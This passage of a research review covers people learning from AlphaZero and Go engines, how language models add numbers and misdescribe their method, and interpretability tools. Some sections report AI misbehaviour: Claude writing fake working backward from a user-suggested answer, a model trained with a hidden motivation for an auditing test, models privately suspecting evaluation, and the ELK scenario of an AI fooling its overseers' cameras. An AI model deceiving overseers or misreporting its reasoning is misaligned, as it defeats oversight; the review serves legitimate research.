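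The study had no control group that took the test without the lesson, and a larger sample would not fix that. The players might have done better the second time because they had warmed up. They might also have learned to look for quiet, strange-looking moves because the answers tended to be of that kind. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it because they search for non-obvious ideas anyway. Yet the first player's score rose from zero to five, which one would also expect if the player had just worked out what kind of puzzle this was.

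The team could have tested for this with little extra work. Each grandmaster studied a different set of concepts, so in the third phase each could also have solved some puzzles based on another player's concepts. Equal improvement on both kinds of puzzle would mean the players had learned AlphaZero's general style, while improvement only on the concepts they had studied would mean they had learned something more specific.

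The players also learned without anyone stating what they were learning. The paper describes the bishop-and-queen concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, which fits a great deal of good chess. It calls the common element in two of its examples "perhaps not immediately clear". To explain the concept further, the team mapped its relationship to named concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The players could still have learned it, since people regularly pick up patterns from examples that they can't put into words. But the learning is hard to verify, because without a stated rule that an examiner could use to construct examples and counterexamples, the only way to check whether a position fits the concept is to use AlphaZero's network.

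The results also don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Both filters came before the human study, and the first removed every concept that a weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn quickly from examples. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction with few non-zero weights. The figure of eight concepts out of 13 therefore applies only to concepts that had already been heavily selected for ease of teaching. The filters may have removed the ideas that make AlphaZero hardest to understand.

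### Go players before and after AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger but less controlled record of people learning from a machine. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman Go program to judge the quality of each decision. It found that decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and this novelty became associated with higher decision quality.

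The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, describes a study by Choi and colleagues that found decision quality was fairly stable until a free engine came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. In a natural experiment the review also describes, Go professionals serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such an engine, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The soldiers provide the untaught control group that the chess study lacked, though an imperfect one, since military service could also have reduced the time they spent on Go.

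It is less clear what the players learned. They might have understood why the program's moves were good, or they might have memorised its moves for common positions. Either would raise the average quality of their decisions, particularly in the opening, where the same positions recur. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying the program's solutions and passing them on.

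Shin's result on novelty doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a move that is new in the record of human games may be one the player studied with an engine the night before. The quality measure has a related weakness. If players learn from one Go program and another evaluates their moves, those who memorise the first program's answers will score well. Winning more games wouldn't settle the question either, because the average win rate stays at half even if everyone improves.

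Players who understand a sequence of moves should be able to adapt it to positions they haven't memorised. In Go, a corner sequence that is excellent on an empty board can be a mistake if a distant stone changes the outcome of a ladder. A player who knows the sequence's purpose will adapt, whereas one who has only memorised it will play it anyway. Researchers could compare decisions in pairs of positions like this, or measure how quickly the improvement fades once a game leaves the lines that people study. Go games do leave those lines, and *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that both amateurs and professionals have noticeably improved with AI tutors. Players have therefore probably gained more than a stock of moves, but an average over millions of decisions can't separate understanding from memorisation.

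### Michie's standard

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed a test for what people gain from a machine that learns. He distinguished three levels:

- Weak machine learning improves the machine's own performance with more data.
- Strong machine learning also expresses what it has learned in symbols that a person can read, such as rules.
- Ultra-strong machine learning also teaches people, so that they measurably improve at the task.

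*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) makes the test for the highest level stricter by requiring people to do better on new cases than they would have by studying examples on their own.

This comparison is necessary because a bad explanation can be worse than none. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Lun Ai, 2020) reports an experiment in which people learned simple two-player games. Machine-learned rules helped them significantly, compared with learning alone, if the rules were within the limits of what people can take in and apply. People given rules that exceeded those limits performed significantly worse than those who learned alone. A test that measured only improvement over the lesson could miss this harm.

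Quality ratings don't reliably show whether an explanation helps people learn. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* compared three groups learning a strategy: one taught itself, one got explanations generated with a language model, and one got short explanations by experts. The experts' explanations helped learners who were already doing well, but the generated ones did not, even though they were rated higher for quality.

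By this standard, the chess study is promising but incomplete. The grandmasters did better on puzzles they hadn't seen, which is the hardest part of Michie's test to fake. But Schut and colleagues didn't compare them with players who studied by themselves, and the lesson contained no explanation beyond AlphaZero's own moves. In that respect, the grandmasters were teaching themselves from examples that AlphaZero chose and answered. The concepts also don't meet the requirement for strong machine learning, since a person can't read a list of 16,384 weights as a rule. In Michie's levels, a machine states its knowledge before teaching it, but AlphaZero may have taught the grandmasters something without doing so.

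The Go record comes closer to the standard on having a comparison group, because the Korean soldiers kept playing without the engine and did not improve. It is further from the standard on explanation, because a Go engine of this kind gives its preferred moves and an estimate of who is winning, and the players had to work out any reasons themselves.

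## How language models add numbers and how they say they do it

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can put its reasons into words, so researchers can compare its account of a calculation with what its network did. Anthropic tried this with 36 + 59. Its model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 and, when asked how, replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Schools teach this method, but when the researchers traced the calculation, they found that the model had used a different one.

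### Two pathways to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude works on two parts of the sum at the same time. One pathway estimates the sum's size by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other handles only the last digits, looking up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5.

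Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough pathway narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 means the sum is 95. Claude doesn't need a separate carrying step, because the rough estimate of the whole sum already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

The lookup step resembles what people do, since most of us have also memorised the sums of one-digit numbers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains why a network needs such a step. A unit in the network adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough. Suppose a single unit had to detect every pair that makes 95, including 36 + 59 and 35 + 60. The pairs 36 + 60 and 35 + 59 use the same four numbers, so their inputs have the same combined total as those of the first two pairs. The unit would therefore also switch on for at least one of them, although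 they make 96 and 94. An intermediate step that recognises particular combinations avoids this problem.

Claude uses the same lookup outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicts the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" lookup with a "9 plus 9" one, the predicted year changed to 1998.

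### How attribution graphs trace a calculation

The researchers found these pathways with an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal signals contributed to an answer and by how much. They build one like this:

1. They train a substitute for the layers that process information at each token. The substitute for Claude has 30 million features, which are units that often respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. On average only 235 are active at any token.
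2. They run the prompt and add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. With these corrections, the two models give identical results on that prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to every later one. These contributions add up to the later feature's total input.
4. They remove the features and connections that hardly affected the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones together.

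The corrections are unexplained and sizable. The best substitute for Claude had a reconstruction error of about 22%. The graph also treats attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, as fixed. It can show that information about 36 and 59 reached the equals sign, but not why attention moved it there. It also leaves out inactive features, even though switching a feature off can matter. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

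The graph describes a substitute for Claude, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" feature, the last-digit pathway weakened, the rough pathway stayed mostly intact, and Claude confidently answered 98, which is the right size for the original sum but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. The tests are good evidence that the two pathways are separate, though the second result shows that the explanation is incomplete.

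### Numbers on a circle

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, asked how a network represents numbers such as 36 and 59. They studied three open models with six to eight billion weights (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

They found that these models place numbers on several circles at once. On the circle with period 10, each step of one is a tenth of a turn, so all numbers with the same last digit are at the same point. The number 36 is at 6 tenths of a turn and 59 is at 9 tenths. Adding the angles gives 15 tenths, which is one full turn and another 5 tenths, and that is where the numbers ending in 5 are. The other circles work the same way:

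| Period of the circle | 36 | 59 | Combined turn | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 5/5, the same as 0 | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 15/10, the same as 5/10 | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | The last two digits are 95 |

The last circle alone would be enough if the network were perfectly precise. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart, so a small error is much less likely to change the last digit.

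A number a has a position on each circle, given by two numbers, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), where T is the circle's period. The models also represent the size of a along a straight line, so four circles and a line take nine numbers. Going round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, like the coil of a spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the structure a generalised helix.

The idea came from research on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 6 is 3). Kantamneni and Tegmark credit Ziming Liu and colleagues with discovering in 2022 that small transformers learn to solve new problems of this kind when they represent numbers on a circle. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described how such a network adds by combining angles, a method now called the Clock. Another team soon found that some equally small networks use a different method,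 called the Pizza. A circle naturally suits a task that wraps around, so it was more surprising to find circles in models trained on general text, doing ordinary sums.

Models don't always develop circles, however. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, whether circles appear depends on how the software splits numbers into tokens. If an answer takes several tokens, the network has to solve problems that wrap around at 1,000, and it develops circles. If the answer fits in one token, whether it develops them depends on the training algorithm. A model can also use its circles for problems other than addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that changing the circular features Llama uses for addition also changes its answers to problems about cycles, such as the calendar, and that the circles still have periods of 2, 5 and 10 for those problems.

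### How much the circles explain

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the models use the helix to get their answers. They gave GPT-J a sum, say 12 + 59, replaced its internal state for 12 with the state for 36, and measured how much the model's score for 95, the answer to 36 + 59, rose. In the most effective layer, copying the whole state raised the score by 8.34 on average. Copying only the nine-number helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Copying a general-purpose statistical summary, also with nine numbers, raised it by 6.13.

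That tests how GPT-J represents the first number. To study the addition itself, they looked at individual neurons and found that about 1% of them were enough to solve 80% of the sums GPT-J normally gets right. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with smooth waves calculated from the helix, the model did roughly 75% as well as with the real inputs. The circles therefore explain most, but not all, of how GPT-J adds small numbers.

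The missing part includes the central step, combining two angles into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network uses a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The cosine addition rule gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59) = −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees, the position of 5. But the researchers couldn't isolate this calculation in the network. The helix also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, and Llama may use other methods alongside it.

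Ameisen and colleagues think the circles and the pathways in Claude are largely two descriptions of the same kind of process, in which only the right answer fits both the coarse and the precise calculations. The match isn't exact, because waves of this kind don't describe some of Claude's features well, such as those that detect that a sum starts with 9.

### Answer, justification and self-report

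Both accounts use concepts from human mathematics, whereas some of AlphaZero's concepts may be unique to machines. A student who has learned some trigonometry can follow the circles, and anyone who estimates a shopping bill can follow the two pathways. But hardly anyone adds by rotating angles, and Claude described a different method that involved neither angles nor estimates. Researchers therefore had to study the network itself to explain its method in human terms.

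Those words were still a perfectly good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95. A correct answer, a correct justification of it and a correct report of how the model reached it are separate achievements. The first case below is Claude's, and the other two are made up:

| Case | Answer | Justification | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers 95 and writes that it carried the 1 | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |
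| It answers 95 and writes that it combined an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 5 | Correct | Incomplete, since the estimate might be too far off | Correct |
| Its lookup goes wrong, it answers 94, and it writes that it combined an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 4 | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |

An incorrect self-report can mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, whereas a model whose estimate is too high could answer 105. An engineer who believed Claude's account wouldn't think to look for that error.

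Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why Claude's report was wrong. Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, who describe carrying. It had to learn to produce the answer directly, with no such description to copy, and training rewarded whatever method worked.

Claude might also carry the 1 in a part of the calculation that the graph misses. Other models contain information about carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) detected it in a Llama model with probes, and *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that when models add several numbers, their internal states for the same digit group by the incoming carry. But any network that has worked out 95 already has this information, because if one of the two numbers ends in 6 and their sum ends in 5, the addition must involve a carry.

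A better test is to change the supposed carry and see whether the answer changes to match. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for methods of interpreting networks, describes an attempt that seemed to succeed, but in its examples the carry and the tens digit of the answer always changed together. The test failed completely on random examples where the two could change separately. So there is little evidence that these models use a separate carry when they answer immediately, though nobody has ruled it out in Claude.

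### People's explanations and written sums

People also misdescribe their own mental processes. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour, citing a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. It would be unfair to hold a language model to a standard that people don't meet.

The comparison is limited because a person who adds 36 and 59 by carrying works through the steps deliberately and can usually report them, though not how they remembered that 6 + 9 is 15. For Claude, the entire sum seems to be like that one remembered fact. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), an Anthropic paper from July 2026 finds a similar division in models generally, where a small set of internal representations is available for report while most processing stays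 automatic.

Another reply is that 36 + 59 is too easy. Claude wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have produced 95. When a model writes out the steps of a longer sum before answering, the written carries may help produce the answer.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this on sums of two, four and six digits, using Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion weights, at three stages of its training. After the final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, writing out the steps raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on problems the model finished both with and without them. At the earlier stages the gain was not statistically significant. The earlier versions also got more answers right with the final version's working than with their own.

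Dalton then stopped the model from attending to particular lines as it continued. Hiding only the line that used a carry, such as "3 + 5 + 1 = 9", did little more damage than hiding a random line. The model could still recover the 1 from the line before, "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1". When he hid both lines, the fully trained model changed the relevant digit significantly more often than when he hid a random pair. Other digits changed too, so losing the carry may not fully explain the effect, but the model did use the written carries to some extent.

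He had much less success with carries inside the network. Probes could read them, but when he swapped the relevant part of the internal state between the two problems in each of 64 pairs, the fully trained model gave the predicted answer only 12.5% of the time. A cruder swap never worked. A model that writes "carry the 1" while working out an answer may therefore be describing its line-by-line method correctly, even if it finds each line's small sum some other way.

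However, models don't always use the steps they write. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. Claude wrote 0.8 for the cosine as if it had calculated it. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's working changed to match. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 64, Claude wrote 8 whatever answer they suggested.

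### Whether self-reports have improved

Newer models' explanations do contain useful information about their behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each one would decide in a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has closed 30% of the gap to perfect accuracy. The models' own explanations closed between 11% and 37% of that gap, and they helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.

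The explanations were also sometimes badly wrong, and between 5% and 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men, explaining that it wouldn't take active measures. But it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes. Explanations improved with model size in one family of open models but showed no clear trend among the leading companies' models.

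This test would not catch Claude's mistake, because an explanation can predict behaviour very well and still describe the wrong computation. Someone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would correctly predict nearly all its answers to small sums, since both methods give the same results.

Other researchers change a model's internal state and test whether it can detect the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes detect and name an inserted concept, though not consistently. VentureBeat reports that older Claude models did much worse, which suggests some improvement. But Singh and colleagues found that four open models often confused an inserted concept with one that the prompt had suggested. The models may detect something unusual without identifying its source as internal. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*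 (2026) has since found internal components that affect whether a model reports an insertion and what location it gives, so at least some of these reports depend on the internal state.

Developers can also train models to report on themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models often lack this ability at first, but after training, a model explains its own computations better than other models can. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), accurate self-reports lagged far behind the ability to make the decisions, then appeared suddenly. These results fit Anthropic's explanation, since learning to do a task seems to be different from learning to describe how one does it.

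A developer could train Claude to say that it combined a rough estimate with a last digit. That report would be correct for 36 + 59, but Claude might only be reciting it, as it now recites the school method. Researchers could test this by suppressing the "ends in 6" feature again and asking Claude how it got 98. If its report depends on the calculation, its account of the last digit should change too.

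## New words and translators for what models represent

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method a person would expect instead of the one its network used. Any tool that puts a network's internal state into words can make the same mistake, reporting what a person would find natural instead of what the network represents. Most of the time the two reports would be the same. When they differ, people who train the tool by marking its reports right or wrong can catch the mistake only if they already know some other way what the network represents.

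### Direct translators and human simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The SmartVault guards a diamond, and an AI controls its locks and other equipment. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in a video from the vault's camera and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video can look good because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

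The developers therefore add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks for the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
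- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

Here is how each would answer in four made-up cases:

| Event | Camera picture | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photo over the lens | Obviously a photo | No | No |
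| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can check the first three cases, and both reporters get them right, so training on those cases doesn't favour either one. People would be fooled by the fourth case, so they can't label it correctly. If they labelled it anyway, training would favour the human simulator, which makes the same mistake.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, since an AI that searches for good-looking plans may find one that fools every camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another idea, rewarding a reporter if its answers vary with the details of the predictor's state. But a reporter could get this reward by using the state as a source of randomness to pick a story that fits the video, so that its answers depend on the state without reporting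 what it represents.

The SmartVault is also an easy case in one respect, because everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be missing. Even a perfect direct translator would have trouble with a concept unique to machines, because humans have no term for it.

### Whether people need new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words for what models represent. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that even seemingly shared concepts would differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment-M, with M for machine, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has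 worked out yet.

A useful word also has to be at the right level of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one particular table, because it would almost never come up. A list of every calculation in a network is too detailed in the same way. "Thing" applies to everything, so it conveys very little, and a description of only a network's inputs and outputs is closer to being too general like this. Hewitt and colleagues want words in between, like "doomscroll" or the vaguer "vibe", that people can reuse in many situations and combine with other words. The concept should also be just beyond what people already understand, so they can learn it with some help.

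Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words might convey any concept without a new word, but they say it would be too clumsy to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words, but it weakens the claim in the paper's title. If existing words can describe a concept, then people can understand it with their existing vocabulary, only more slowly.

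Hewitt and colleagues' first experiments mostly taught human ideas to a machine. In one, Google's model Gemma had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guessing succeeds within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its chance of success was only about 20%. A new word that the researchers had trained to mean "varied" made Gemma's guesses much more diverse.

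In another experiment, meant to convey a concept from machine to human, the team trained a new word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. They then asked for answers that were "extremely" or "extremely not" what the word meant. For a tiramisu recipe, the "extremely" request produced rich, effusive prose and the "extremely not" request produced a refusal. On average, Gemma rated the "extremely" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not" answers 3.2. This shows that a new word can carry a model's own preference and still work with ordinary words such as "extremely" and "not". However, the gap is small, and anyone could have learned from the ratings alone that Gemma rates refusals low.

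### Asking a model to define a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, took the next step and asked the model what its new words meant:

1. They add a word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3, in a version with four billion weights. The word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word.
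2. They collect answers that share some property, such as being one sentence long, and pair each with a request that ends "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank.
3. They train only the new embedding, to make those answers more likely. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.
4. They ask the model for synonyms of the word, or ask it a dozen questions about the word. A second model condenses the replies to the questions into one instruction.
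5. They put the synonym or instruction into a request in place of the new word, and measure whether it has the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation.

In these results, 0% means no change from Gemma's normal answers, and 100% means that its answers showed the property as strongly as the training examples did:

| Property | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
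| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions are surprisingly effective, given that the training examples contained no definitions. But the bottom row shows that a description can pass this test without being a good definition. The team had trained the word on intentionally incorrect answers. Following the resulting description would produce replies such as a random word, a string of characters or a refusal to engage. Such replies score very highly as wrong answers, but they aren't what most people mean by a wrong answer. Someone who read the description would expect gibberish and might not anticipate a confident statement that Paris is in Spain.

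In an informal early test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "one sentence long". When asked for "a lack answer", Gemma shortened its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe, after a short introduction, was just "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat". The word also cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they have a consistent effect on models but seem, to people, unrelated to the original word.

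Some of the examples may have simpler explanations. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing from it. Both models come from Google, so the shared quirk could be due to similar training. Several synonyms also look like remnants of the word that the embedding started from. The embedding for "short" began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The one for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which had almost no effect. Repeating the training from different starting words would show which synonyms belong to the learned meaning.

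People already understand all seven properties in the table. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine concept with a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. A person can't judge this by reading the answers. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the model was given five examples instead. This is good evidence that a word can give people control over a property they can't see, though they don't learn from the word what the property is. The property may partly be brevity, since 63% of the answers were also short.

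### Learning from a model in conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should teach people its concepts in conversation. A definition is the same for every reader, but the model would keep track of what each person knows, offer help without being asked, and choose examples and quizzes to fit. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts did not have this kind of help. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chess program that can talk detects that a player understands sacrifices but has trouble with quieter positions. It then introduces a concept under a new name, "super_chess_37", and sets puzzles on the part the player is missing.

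Kim and colleagues would measure a person's understanding of a concept by how often they correctly predict whether it applies to new examples. After a lesson on concept 37, for instance, a player would see new positions and predict whether each one shows the concept. The machine supplies the correct answers, so a lesson that merely sounds convincing would not raise the player's score. If nobody can compute the answers, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring success at a practical task, such as whether the player's rating goes up.

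The score needs a baseline because if 20 of 100 new positions show the concept, a player who learned nothing can get 80% right by always answering "no". The test should use a balanced set of positions, or compare the student with someone who guessed from the same examples without a lesson.

This is a proposal, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge its problems. Each conversation goes differently, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Models often can't explain their own behavior accurately, so a model may teach a wrong account of itself without any deception. A deceptive model could leave out information deliberately, and for such models they recommend examining the network directly. They also suggest combining the two methods by questioning a model while researchers change its internal state, much as surgeons talk to an awake patient during brain surgery. Researchers could then check whether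 the model's explanations are consistent with the changes they see.

### Turning internal states into text

In May 2026 Anthropic released a tool that describes a model's internal states in text. The tool, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and writes a text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reproduced numbers are close to the originals. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, for instance, the text showed that the model had already planned to end on "rabbit".

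This reward avoids asking people which descriptions they like, but it does not guarantee a direct translation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful or easily interpreted text. The two networks could in principle develop a private code in which, for example, "lack" means brevity. The text could also score well by summarising what the model had just read, because the reconstructor began as a copy of the same model and might work out much of the internal state from a good summary. The text would then reveal little about what the model was doing with the information.

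In the strongest test, researchers knew the right answer because Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation. This motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An automated auditor then had to find the motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other tools for examining networks.

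Another result attracted more attention but is harder to judge. Claude seems to suspect it is being tested more often than it says. The descriptions showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. Claude may well have noticed the difference between the two. But an internal state contains a lot of information about the text the model is reading, so a verbalizer that behaved like a human simulator would also write "this looks like a test" more often when the text looks like a test.

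Changing the internal state can help distinguish between these explanations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the tool, reports that Anthropic's researchers changed the model's output by editing a description and applying the edit to the model. In those examples, the description must have captured something the model used. The post also warns against rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions, since the model might learn to satisfy the reader.

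The tool sometimes invents details. One description quoted "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain those words. Readers can catch that error by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to verify. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. Using the tool everywhere would also take a lot of compute, since it writes hundreds of tokens for every internal state it describes.

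Other tools produce single words instead of prose. The Jacobian lens lists the concepts a middle layer represents by estimating how changes to that layer's internal state affect what the model does later. The original version averaged these effects over many tokens, some of which added mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar internal states, calculates the effects separately for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. This version more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, the original lens showed that the small set of concepts a model can report also carries its multi-step reasoning. Even an accurate list of words could miss the network's more automatic processing.

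Anthropic wants these tools soon because reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems in future (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal state directly. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain every mechanism in a network to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

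### The case that machine concepts are not alien

All this work would be easier if capable systems developed much the same concepts as people. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because they are all modelling the same world. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, the blogger tsogt accepts this hypothesis and concludes that weaker models can interpret stronger ones.

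There is some support for this in evidence that networks are more readable than they first seemed. Early researchers found neurons in image networks that seemed to combine unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire now thinks they misread much of this evidence. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one famous image network were easy to interpret, but that ordinary design improvements raised the share to 99–100% without changing the network's size or training data. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and says researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights.

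But these networks learned from pictures that people took or text that people wrote, so any human concepts they share may come from that data. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human games. Probes found many human concepts in its network but left much of the later layers unexplained. Networks can also develop similar concepts that people don't share. If "lack" means brevity in both Gemma and Gemini, that is slight evidence that networks are converging on each other rather than on people.

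Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to grow. They argue that models looked increasingly human as they approached human ability, but that a system that can do things nobody can do will probably have concepts nobody has. That is plausible for a program like AlphaGo, but superhuman ability alone doesn't imply new concepts. A pocket calculator multiplies far better than any person and needs no concept that people lack. Researchers could test the two views by repeating the synonym experiment on increasingly large models. Machine-only synonyms should become rarer if convergence is right and more common if Hewitt and colleagues are. A single small Gemma model can't settle the question, because its odd synonyms might only be due to its size.

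### The objection that these concepts are not real things

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, doubt that there is anything definite to translate. They accuse the field that studies how AI systems work of reification, which means treating an abstraction as a real thing.

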